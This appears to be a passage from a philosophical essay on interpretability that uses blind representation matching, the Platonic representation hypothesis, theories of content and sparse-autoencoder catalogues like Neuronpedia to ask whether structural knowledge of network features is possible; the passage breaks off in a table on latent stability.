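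A failed match doesn't always mean that the structures differ. In one test with ten classes, the pairing with the smallest mismatch was completely correct. An approximate method reduced the mismatch but never found that pairing, and it matched only 33.5 per cent of the classes correctly. Schnaus and colleagues developed a better search method, but its running time grows with the fifth power of the number of items, so twice as many items take about 32 times as long. In their tests, the method could prove that it had found the best pairing for up to 40 classes.

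Schnaus and colleagues also matched larger sets, drawn from collections of 100 classes, and often did well with sets of fewer than 40. However, they used the correct pairing to select classes whose distances agreed closely in the two models. Such sets therefore exist, but someone without the labels couldn't have selected them this way. CLIP, which had learned from images with captions, was the most successful vision model on most of these larger problems. Schnaus and colleagues doubt that blind matching will work for abstract concepts such as "freedom of speech", which may appear in text but not in images.

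### Colours

The Qualia Structure researchers have used a similar method to compare people's experiences of colour. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red–green colour blindness to rate how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Since nobody rated more than 162 pairs, the researchers pooled ratings within groups of 128 people and compared the groups.

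They used Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which minimises the same kind of mismatch as in the cat and dog example. For each colour in one group, it gives every colour in the other group a probability of being the partner, rather than choosing a single one. The most probable partner was the same colour 51 per cent of the time when both groups had typical vision and 57 per cent when both were colour-blind, compared with 1.1 per cent by chance. Between groups with typical vision, the same colour was among the five most probable partners 94 per cent of the time.

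Only 3.8 per cent of the matches between a group with typical vision and a colour-blind group were correct. Reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind structure but far apart in the typical one. In one such comparison, the two sets of dissimilarities still had a correlation of 0.66, so structures can be broadly similar and still fail to match.

The contrast between correlation and matching is sharper in an earlier study of language models. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 93 colours as numerical codes and asked for ratings on the scale that people had used. For comparison, they calculated distances in RGB and LAB, two standard systems for describing colours by three numbers. They matched each structure to the ratings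 of people with typical vision:

| Source of the structure | Correlation with people | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB correlates with human ratings almost as well as GPT-4 does, but matching with it barely beats chance. Correlation is calculated with each colour already paired with itself, whereas matching has to find those pairs among all the alternatives. This study combined all 426 participants, which gives steadier averages than groups of 128, so the 91.4 per cent doesn't mean that GPT-4 is more like people than people are like one another. The study also used only the models' written ratings, so it didn't test whether a network's internal representations of colour have the same structure.

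### Translating between text embeddings

A text embedding is a vector that represents the meaning of a whole passage. Different embedding models give the same passage unrelated vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a system called vec2vec that learns to translate one model's vectors into another's. They trained it on a million passages for each model, with no passages in common, so it never received two vectors for the same text. Training rewards a translator for meeting four conditions:

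- A second network can't distinguish translated vectors from the target model's real ones.
- Translating a vector into the other space and back returns the original.
- A vector that passes through the translator's shared internal space and back to its own model also comes out unchanged.
- The dot products between vectors stay the same after translation.

To test the system, Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 8,192 new texts and checked whether the closest vector in the target space belonged to the same text. A random guess would be right about 0.01 per cent of the time. Between embedding models built on different base networks, the closest vector was the right one 82 to almost 100 per cent of the time. Results were as good between models with the same kind of base network, but their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation, which left little room for improvement.

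This success doesn't prove that pairwise relations are enough. Jha and colleagues also tried Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which uses only distances within each space, on models with different base networks. It found the right text about 0 per cent of the time, even though they gave it an advantage by using the same texts on both sides. The distances may not contain enough information, or the method may have missed the best pairing, as approximate methods did in the experiment with images and words.

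The translator also has information about how the vectors spread out across each space, since its translations, taken together, must resemble the target model's real vectors. But pairwise relations are essential, since accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to 0 when Jha and colleagues removed the condition on dot products.

Training often fails. Only three of 15 attempts with models that had different base networks reached 80 per cent accuracy, and Jha and colleagues report the best of several attempts for each pair of models. The translators also need a lot of data. When one of the two models supplied 10,000 vectors instead of a million, accuracy was 1 per cent, but with 50,000 it reached 81 per cent. Translators trained on questions and Wikipedia text worked well on most tweets but much less well on medical records, where accuracy was as low as 1 per cent for some pairs.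 Accuracy for translations to and from CLIP ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

### How much structure networks share

Schnaus and Jha both started from the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. To support it, Huh and colleagues took captioned images, found each image's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, and counted how many the two lists shared. The overlap was larger for more capable models. This test uses the correct pairs of images and captions from the start, so it is easier to pass than blind matching.

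Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger models get higher scores on some measures of similarity by chance. One such measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities in two models at once. With a fixed number of inputs, unrelated vectors get higher CKA scores if they have more dimensions. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best score from any pair of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the larger models are much more likely to get a high score by chance.

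To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions many times and find a threshold τ that the best score exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. If the real score s is above the threshold, the calibrated score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and otherwise it is 0. Suppose that two small models score 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and two large ones score 0.50 with a threshold of 0.42. Both calibrated scores are about 0.14, so the apparent improvement disappears.

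Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. CKA scores correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86 before calibration and only 0.45 afterwards. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, but the models didn't agree on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, and they named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

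Other researchers dispute that only local structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap ignores exact distances while CKA depends on them, so the two measures differ in more than scale. As a large-scale measure that ignores exact distances, the researchers used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. More capable models shared more of these links, even after calibration. The trend weakened when the lengths of shared links also had to agree, but these stricter tests are very demanding. In one, a 1 per cent difference between two lengths cuts a link's contribution to about 0.37.

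Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88 per cent of the links the trees shared joined a point to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local measure. But they also doubt the evidence against convergence on a larger scale. The threshold for the best pair of layers rises as a model's activations spread over more dimensions, so calibration can take more away from larger models' scores. For one family of language models, calibration turned a strong upward trend in CKA into a strong downward one. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. Whether networks converge on global structure therefore remains open.

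Even the agreement about neighbours depends on how fine the comparison is. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapses when researchers add more images but keep the number of neighbours fixed. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of 1,000 images but the nearest 0.01 per cent of 100,000, so the larger test involves much finer distinctions. If the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stays fairly stable.

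Blind matching may not require distances to be exactly the same across networks. Schnaus and colleagues also matched the ten classes using only lists of neighbours. With DINOv2 and one of the language models, they got 59 per cent right on CIFAR-10 and 70 per cent on CINIC-10, compared with 69.5 and 79 per cent using distances.

### Shared attributes and SAE latents

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why networks agree about neighbours more than about distances. They suggest that networks largely agree on which attributes an object has, and represent the object as a sum of directions for those attributes, but give the attributes different weights. Suppose a cat is an animal, furry and small, a dog is an animal, furry and loyal, and an airplane has none of these attributes. If a network uses perpendicular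 directions and equal weights, the cosine between "cat" and "dog" is 2/3. If another network gives "animal" and "furry" half the weight of the rest, the cosine is

(0.25 + 0.25) / (0.25 + 0.25 + 1) = 1/3

In both networks the dog is closer to the cat than the airplane is, but the distances are different.

To test this, Bangachev and colleagues trained SAEs on the embeddings of many models and represented each input by the strengths of its latents. The relations between inputs were usually more similar across models in this form than in the original embeddings. They also found that language models and text embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, and suggest that a network's estimate of a word is less noisy when it has seen the word more often.

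These comparisons were between inputs, not latents, and the researchers had already paired those inputs. The experiments with images, colours and texts also matched data points or concepts. To match latents blindly, we would pair the latents of two SAEs using only the relations within each dictionary.

The angles between directions may not contain enough information to match two dictionaries. Bangachev and colleagues found that the directions in SAE dictionaries are close to perpendicular, especially in models with more dimensions. If they were exactly perpendicular, they would all be the same distance apart, and every way of matching the latents of two dictionaries of the same size would fit equally well. Activation similarity might work better, because it can reveal groups of latents that the angles don't. Dictionaries are also very large. If the running time of Schnaus and colleagues'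 method kept growing at the same rate, matching the 16,384 latents in one of Bangachev and colleagues' dictionaries would take about ten trillion times as long as matching 40 classes. Many latents might not have a counterpart, since different SAEs learn different ones.

### Identifying an item and being that item

A successful blind match shows that the pattern of relations was distinctive enough to identify an item, but not that the item is nothing more than its place in the pattern. DINOv2's embedding of cats and a language model's embedding of the word "cat" have corresponding places, but they are different vectors in different networks. Even a translated vector can differ from its target. For one pair of models, vec2vec found the right text almost every time, although the translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.82 with the real ones.

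Kawakita and colleagues regard matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same colour experiences. They don't conclude that GPT-4 experiences colour, even though its ratings match those of people. The philosopher Keith Allen makes the same point about language models in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. Allen also argues that two people could experience every colour differently while the similarities between the colours stayed the same. Blind matching could not detect such a difference, because it uses only the similarities.

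An epistemic structural realist could say the same about features. Blind matching ignores any intrinsic natures features have, so its success is no evidence against them. But the cat example gives no reason to believe in them either. The two embeddings differ in relations that the matching left out, since photographs activate one and words activate the other. An ontic structural realist can therefore accept that the embeddings are different things with corresponding places in two concrete structures.

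The experiments count against the idea that relations within a network are too uniform to identify anything. They don't support Russell's claim that abstract structure is enough, because the researchers knew which relations they were comparing. We also can't learn what the items represent from the relations alone. Schnaus and colleagues could conclude that a set of photographs showed cats because the items on the language model's side of the match were already paired with words. If we matched two networks that nobody could interpret, we might learn that the twelfth item in one corresponds to the thirtieth in the other, but not that either represents cats.

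## Whether what a feature represents is part of its structure

If we can't work out what a network's features represent from the relations within the network, then a feature's content is the strongest candidate for something that a description of its relations leaves out. The state of the hardware and the coordinates of a direction are weaker candidates, because both can change while the feature stays the same.

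### Vehicle and content

For a feature, the vehicle is usually a direction in activation space, and the content is what that direction represents. Williams and colleagues point out that finding a network's vehicles and finding their contents are different research projects. A theory of content has to explain why a direction represents cats, for example, rather than dogs or anything cat-shaped. Williams and colleagues suggest that content might depend on such things as inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles.

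*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* treats a pattern of activations as a representation *of* a feature, so "feature" means the content represented. If a feature is a property such as being a cat, we would not expect to learn its nature by studying a network. The question is harder if a feature is the vehicle, meaning the activation pattern that represents the content, or the vehicle and content together.

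### Two identical networks

A language model receives text only as code numbers. A program called a tokenizer assigns a number to each token, using a table that is separate from the network's weights. One can therefore imagine two identical networks whose codes stand for different words.

Suppose that two towns, Easton and Weston, each have a tower, a castle, a river and a railway bridge. In Easton the bridge is by the tower and the river is by the castle, and in Weston it is the other way round. Each town has a guidebook. The guidebooks are the same word for word, except that "bridge" and "river" have changed places. One company trains a network on the Easton guidebook and another company trains one on the Weston guidebook, with these codes:

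| | Easton | Weston |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the guidebook | The bridge is by the tower | The river is by the tower |
| Code for "bridge" | 417 | 902 |
| Code for "river" | 902 | 417 |
| What the network receives (other codes written as words) | The 417 is by the tower | The 417 is by the tower |

If the networks start with the same random weights and go through the text in the same order, training adjusts them in the same way, so they finish with identical weights. An SAE trained on either network might learn a latent that fires on 417. This latent responds to "bridge" in one network and "river" in the other, but its direction, cosines, strengths and effects on the score of every code are the same in both. If we ask what is by the tower, both networks give 417 the highest score. The tokenizers turn this into "bridge" for Easton and "river" for Weston, and both answers are correct.

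The two networks have the same vehicles, but their contents may differ. If they do, content isn't intrinsic to a network, because the two networks could be duplicates down to the charge in their capacitors, and duplicates never differ in their intrinsic properties. If the contents are the same, content might be intrinsic to the network as a whole, but not to a single direction, because any direction taken alone is a duplicate of any other. A latent would then get its content from its relations to the network's other parts. In both cases content depends on relations, so it is not the hidden nature that an epistemic structural realist expects. Whether a description of the relations inside the network would still omit content depends on the theory of content.

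### Content as role within the system

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends conceptual role theory, which says that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. The paper argues against the idea that a word's meaning comes from the thing it refers to. "Justice" refers to no object, and we understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist. Even a postage stamp needs none of the physical features we associate with stamps, since intelligent ants might use pheromones instead of paper. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have the letter delivered, so the concept depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery.

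For the same reason, they think we can tell what a language model means only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture or training data. People's concepts shaped the text they wrote, so a network that learns to predict the text may recover the relations among those concepts, much as we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements.

On this theory, the latents in the Easton and Weston networks have the same content because they have the same role. The content is something like "the thing by the tower", and neither latent represents bridges as opposed to rivers. A researcher could work this out from the weights and activations alone.

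Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that indefinitely many systems of concepts are coherent, and that coherence can't explain why one of them fits our world. This is close to Newman's objection to Russell. The description "the thing by the tower" identifies a bridge only if "tower" already refers to towers, and in a network "tower" has only its own role to give it that reference.

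A defender could reply that the guidebooks are unrealistically short. Longer guidebooks would include facts such as that engineers build bridges and rivers flood, and swapping two codes would no longer turn true descriptions of both towns into the same numbers. In a large vocabulary, every word probably has a unique role, just as every node has a unique position in most large graphs. But a code's unique position in the pattern doesn't connect the pattern to any town.

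Very few connections may be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave language models small text grids, with a few examples of how words such as "left" or "north" applied to them. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply related words that were not in the examples, even in rotated grids. It seems to have already represented how the directions relate to one another, and to have needed the examples only to apply the directions to a particular grid.

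*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) notes that role theory is most convincing for logical words because they don't refer to things in the world. Two rules cover "and": we may infer a conjunction from its two sentences, and either sentence from the conjunction. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that such relations are enough for logical words.

Even for "and", a table of relations among codes isn't enough to identify the operation. Suppose a network combines the codes 1 and 2 so that 1 with 1 gives 1, and every other combination gives 2. If 1 stands for "true" and 2 for "false", the operation is "and". If 1 stands for "false" and 2 for "true", it is "or". The inference rules for "and" avoid this ambiguity because they concern which sentences to accept, but the table doesn't show which code stands for "true".

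Piantadosi and Hill count reference as one optional part of a concept's full role. If the role of the Easton latent includes referring to a bridge, the two latents have different roles after all, but then their content no longer comes only from relations among internal states.

### Content as resemblance

A map of Easton represents the town partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. Some philosophers explain representation in brains and networks in the same way. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes a structural correspondence as a pairing of internal states with external things that preserves the pattern of relations. The relations can be of different kinds. In a rat's hippocampus, each "place cell" is most active in a particular location, and the cells for neighbouring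 locations are strongly connected. Connection strength therefore corresponds to closeness in space, and according to several models, rats use this correspondence to plan the shortest route.

Resemblance alone can't distinguish the two latents. The internal structure of each network matches Easton if we pair the latent with the bridge, and matches Weston equally well if we pair it with the river. Williams calls structural correspondences "cheap" and traces the worry back to Newman. Most defenders of the theory, including the philosopher Nicholas Shea, therefore require the system to exploit the correspondence. Drawing on Shea's work, Williams divides this requirement into two:

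- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the internal relations. Shea imagines neurons that differ slightly in colour. The pattern of colours might match something in the environment, but nothing in the brain responds to it.
- **Success relevance.** The system must do better at its tasks because the internal relations match the external ones. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog.

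There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Williams cites a 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who gave models an example pairing France with Paris and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers the models added a particular vector to their activations, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When a model was about to answer "China", the researchers could make it answer "Beijing" by adding the same vector. The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams suggests that a model might calculate the vector as the difference between its activations for "France" and "Paris", in which case it would be using a relation between two activations.

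Success relevance is harder to establish because it depends on what the task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" then fails at naming the capital but succeeds at predicting what people write. To decide which is the model's task, Williams follows Shea in asking why its behaviour persisted. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit survived because those things were usually flies, so the frog fails if it catches anything else. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. If developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers, the reward also depends on what the answers mean.

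With pretraining alone, the guidebook case is unclear because the answer depends on how we describe the task. If the task is to predict codes, both networks have the same task. If it is to predict words, one network succeeds by producing "bridge" and the other by producing "river". Suppose that tourists then rate the networks' directions and give both networks the same ratings, so their weights stay identical. Success now depends on the layout of a particular town, so one latent can represent a bridge and the other a river. The theory gives a definite answer here, but only because it relies on the networks' tasks and history as well as resemblance.

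A network may also exploit a correspondence with something other than what it seems to represent. For example, language models' activations for colour words have roughly the same arrangement as the colours. Williams points out that people's usage of colour words may share this arrangement, and that a model may be relying only on that usage.

### Causal and selective ties

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers mean by "grounding", including links from words to sensory experience and links from words to other words. They argue that only referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about, can explain how a network's states have meaning. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that they have not solved the problem but agrees that this is the relevant kind of grounding. In a later article of the same name, Coelho Mollo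 and Millière set out two requirements:

- The state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
- Evolution, learning or training must have preserved the state because carrying this information was useful.

Smoke carries information about fire, so it meets the first requirement, but it doesn't represent fire. A representation must be able to be wrong. A history of selection makes this possible by giving a state a function it can fail to perform. For example, some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

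By this standard the two latents can have different contents. The Easton guidebook's author saw a bridge and wrote "bridge", which the tokenizer turned into 417. The corresponding chain for the Weston latent starts at a river. These chains are indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they can talk about because they learned of it from others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar argument by Mandelkern and Linzen, who suggest that language models may inherit reference from the community whose text they learn from.

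To meet the selection requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which people reward a model for truthful answers. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in some domains. A model that predicts moves in a board game, for instance, does better if it keeps track of the pieces.

Adding cameras and microphones to a network would not be enough to ground it. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant called a sensorigraph that records everything a person senses and does. A model trained to predict these recordings could connect the word "football" with the sight and sound of a kick. But inside the model, the sight and sound are also activation vectors, and we would still have to explain what those represent.

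The main objection is that the ties to the world may be too weak. Williams notes that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Human ratings have a related weakness, because people reward the answers they believe. If all the raters wrongly thought that Easton's bridge was by the castle, training would favour states that matched their belief rather than the town. People are usually right on simple matters, but then the same states track both the facts and people's opinions, and it is unclear which they have the function of tracking.

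The requirements might also be too easy to meet. In a comment on the later article, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also select the internal states of a simple industrial controller because they guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller's states have content, since they don't think content requires a mind or understanding. More strangely, the requirements make content depend on the past. If a random number generator happened to produce the Easton network's weights, the resulting network would give the same answers, but none of its states would represent anything.

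### Explaining networks without content

The two networks perform the same calculations whatever their latents represent, so content may seem to play no part in explaining how they work. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, discuss a similar, deflationary view about brains. On this view, the contents that matter in an explanation are mathematical, and descriptions of what a brain state is about are only an informal gloss. The mathematical content of our latent would be something like "the projection onto this direction, minus a threshold", which is the same in both networks. Ramstead and colleagues think such an account leads back to contents about the environment.

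The guidebooks suggest why it might. We need content to explain why the Easton network gives visitors correct answers, though not to explain why the latent fires with a certain strength. Suppose the two companies swap tokenizers. If a visitor to Easton asks what is by the tower, the network does the same calculation as before and gives 417 the highest score, but 417 now decodes to "river", which is false. The narrowly mathematical description is the same in both cases, so it can't explain why one answer is correct and the other is false.

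Wolfgang Stegemann, another commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's article, argues that no set of causal relations can amount to meaning, and that the meaning in a network comes entirely from the people who write its training text, set its goals and interpret its output. An epistemic structural realist might welcome the first claim, because it would put meaning beyond any relational description. But if the second claim is also true, the network's features have no meaning of their own for such a description to leave out.

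### Narrow and wide profiles

When researchers report that a latent fires on "bridge", they combine two facts. The latent fires on 417, which follows from the weights of the network and the SAE, and 417 stands for "bridge", which they learn from the tokenizer's table. A *narrow* profile includes only relations inside the network, with inputs and outputs described as codes. A *wide* profile adds relations to words, to the network's training history and to things in the world. The theories of content differ in which profile they need:

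| What determines content | Do the two latents have the same content? | Profile needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role among internal states | Yes | Narrow |
| Resemblance alone | Yes, since each fits both towns | Wide |
| Resemblance that the network exploits | No, if success depends on the town | Wide |
| Causal and selective ties | No | Wide |

All four accounts make content relational. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the meaning they are looking for "intrinsic", but they mean that it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the network. That meaning is extrinsic in Langton and Lewis's sense, because two duplicates can differ in it.

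If content needs the wide profile, nobody can find it by studying activation space alone. A researcher given the Easton network without its tokenizer would know how things are related but not what they are, which Russell thought was true of all of us. If the network were a large language model, the researcher could probably decipher the codes by comparing their statistics with those of English, but this would use knowledge that isn't in the weights. This method wouldn't work for the guidebooks, because the same codes fit two sets of English sentences.

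Unlike Russell's perceiver, the researcher can ask the company for the table. The rest of the wide profile also consists of ordinary facts about texts, training and towns, though some of these facts may be lost or secret. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a network's contents may not match any human concept, in which case we might know all the relevant relations and still struggle to put the content into words. These are serious practical obstacles, but they give no reason to think that content is unknowable in principle.

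### Psillos and the meaning of "structure"

If what a feature represents consists in its relations to words, history and the world, Psillos can answer an apparent counterexample to his argument. The counterexample is a list of the feature's directions, angles and effects, which might leave out what the feature represents. Psillos can reply that the list is incomplete without those relations. Once we add them, nothing about the feature remains for an epistemic structural realist to call unknowable.

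A structural realist might object that counting what a feature represents as part of its structure only changes the meaning of "structure". The word originally referred to relations among directions in activation space, but now it also covers things outside the network, such as guidebooks and rivers. If we can expand the list of what counts as structure whenever a critic finds something missing, no objection could ever show that the list is inadequate.

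This complaint seems unfair because filling the gap isn't our only reason for adding these relations. Many philosophers think that a vehicle's content depends on its causal role, which, as Geiger and colleagues note, includes its causes as well as its effects. The causes of the latent's activity go back beyond the network's first layer, through the code and the word, to the guidebook's author and the bridge. A theory that stopped at the first layer would need a justification for stopping there. Swapping the tokenizers also shows that relations outside the network affect whether the network succeeds.

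Stopping at the first layer is justified if we only want to predict activations, since these depend only on the codes and the weights. The right list therefore depends on what we mean by a feature. If a feature is a vehicle, the Easton and Weston networks have the same feature, and the narrow profile describes it completely. If a feature is a vehicle with a particular content, the networks have different features on any theory that gives their latents different contents, and a complete description needs the wide profile. Psillos's conclusion holds in both cases, because the appropriate list covers everything about the feature, but his argument doesn't establish which list is appropriate.

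An epistemic structural realist about physics may still say that nobody knows what the bridge is like in itself. Such ignorance about the bridge would not stop us from knowing that the latent represents it.

Widening the profile doesn't help anyone who claims to know only abstract structure. Easton and Weston have the same abstract structure, with one landmark by the tower and another by the castle, and so do the histories of the two networks. If we described the wide profiles only up to isomorphism, we again couldn't tell the two latents apart. We can distinguish them only by identifying a particular bridge, a particular river and the texts people wrote about them. This is the concrete structure Psillos had in mind.

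## Whether a catalogue of features is structural knowledge

Public catalogues already list relations of this concrete kind for many millions of SAE latents. A structural realist might welcome these catalogues, because almost everything in them concerns how a latent relates to texts, tokens and other latents. But they give us structural knowledge of a network's features only if the entries are accurate and describe something stable.

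### What an entry contains

Neuronpedia, a public website, lets users search more than 50 million latents and other directions. One of them is latent 84,955 in an SAE of about 262,000 latents, trained on layer 40 of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Neuronpedia's entry for it contains:

- the names of the model, layer and SAE, which a researcher can use to look up the latent's direction
- the texts on which the latent fires most strongly, out of 238,145 passages of 512 tokens each
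- the tokens whose scores it raises most, such as "Resolved", and lowers most, such as "billy"
- the latents whose directions have the highest cosines with its own
- a label, "dashboard development. managed dashboard projects"

The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the label. In one of Neuronpedia's settings, the labelling model receives the tokens that activate a latent most strongly, the 24 tokens around each, and the ten tokens that the latent promotes most. Users can vote on labels and add their own.

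### An argument for the structural realist

A structural realist could argue that such entries are exactly the kind of knowledge we should expect to have:

1. A feature's relational profile exhausts the feature.
2. A catalogue entry records the profile.
3. Therefore, someone who knows the entry knows the feature, and this knowledge is purely structural.

The first premise is plausible if the profile includes the relations that determine content. The only other candidate so far for a feature's nature is a bare identity, from which we would learn nothing.

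The second premise is weaker because it is about features, while the catalogue's entries describe latents, which may not capture any feature of the network. It also overstates how much of a latent's profile an entry records.

### Partial entries and mistaken labels

A complete profile would record how strongly the latent activates on every possible text. The entry for latent 84,955 draws on about 122 million tokens but displays only a few texts, and a labelling model works from a similarly small selection. The label in one Neuronpedia entry is the model's unfinished reasoning, which lists ten tokens, including "Lookout", "locked" and "time", and continues "Let's look for commonalities".

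Even a sensible label may cover only part of an entry. Neuronpedia labels one latent "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", but the tokens it promotes most include "typical", "example" and "sample". The label and the tokens are compatible, since the latent might fire in software manuals just before an example, but someone who read only the label would not know that the latent promotes those tokens. Another latent has two labels, "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and "dashboard", and a passage about a car's dashboard would fit only the second.

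Labels can also be wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested individual latents from published SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One latent labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff", so it fires on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop". Given the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally went on to mention a "coffin". When the researchers strongly suppressed the latent, the model used other words instead, such as "casket".

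A latent in an earlier layer has almost the same label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", but it also fires on "espresso" and on German and Japanese texts about coffee. When Ronge and colleagues amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A reader could not tell from the labels that this latent tracks a subject while the other tracks a string of letters. Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so we don't know how common such errors are.

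An epistemic structural realist can't use the coffin case as evidence of a hidden nature. The latent fires on "coffin" and affects how often the model writes "coffin", and both facts belong to its relational profile. Only the label is wrong, because it generalises from the texts someone looked at to others on which the latent behaves differently.

Scoring the labels catches some of these errors, but not all. Suppose a latent activates only on coffee and its label is "hot drinks". Every text that activates the latent mentions a hot drink, so the label seems to fit. Random texts that don't activate the latent will rarely mention tea, so they are unlikely to reveal that the label is too broad. The research group EleutherAI therefore also tests labels on texts that activate latents with similar directions. If one of those latents activates on tea, its texts would reveal the error.

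### Relations that depend on the dictionary

The list of neighbours describes a latent's place in one dictionary. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The nearest neighbour of (0.6, 0.8) is (0, 1), with a cosine of 0.8. If we add a latent with the direction (0.8, 0.6), it becomes the nearest neighbour, with a cosine of 0.96. The latent at (0.6, 0.8) has not changed, and neither have its cosines with the other two.

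Leask and colleagues added latents in this way to real SAEs for GPT-2 Small, using a method they call stitching. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same layer. The old latents kept their directions and the functions that determine their strengths, so they still fired on the same texts. Removing one of them from the network's real activation would also have the same effect as before. In a TopK SAE, though, a new latent could displace an old one.

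Some insertions improved the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller SAE had missed something. Others made it worse, because the SAE now represented the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". On texts where it fires, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher.

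Larger dictionaries do more than add missing items, however. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE to rebuild the directions of another SAE's latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into components that included scientists, famous people, astronomy, things German and words that start with a capital E. The second SAE accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so such decompositions are rough. But they suggest that whether "Einstein" has its own entry depends partly on the dictionary size someone chose. Leask and colleagues doubt that any size would give a complete list of indivisible features.

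### Whether the same latents return

Even SAEs of the same size can differ. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained the same SAE with different seeds for several language models.

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary. Shuffling them doesn't change the function the SAE computes, so the number 84,955 is a convention. Because Paulo and Belrose couldn't compare latents by number, they used an algorithm that pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one so that the average cosine between partners is as high as possible. They ran it once on the directions that the latents read and once on the directions that they write. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case.

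By this standard, two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their latents, and two for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. To count as a reappearance, a match needed only a cosine of at least 0.7 between written directions. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

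Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same cosine test on three SAEs for Pythia 70M. They varied k, the number of latents a TopK SAE allows to fire on each token.

| Network | Latents in each SAE | What counts as returning | Share that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | A match in one other SAE, by reading and written directions | 30% |
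| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | The same | 42% |
| GPT-2, k = 64 | 16,384 | A match in at least 95% of 95 other SAEs, by written direction | 52% |
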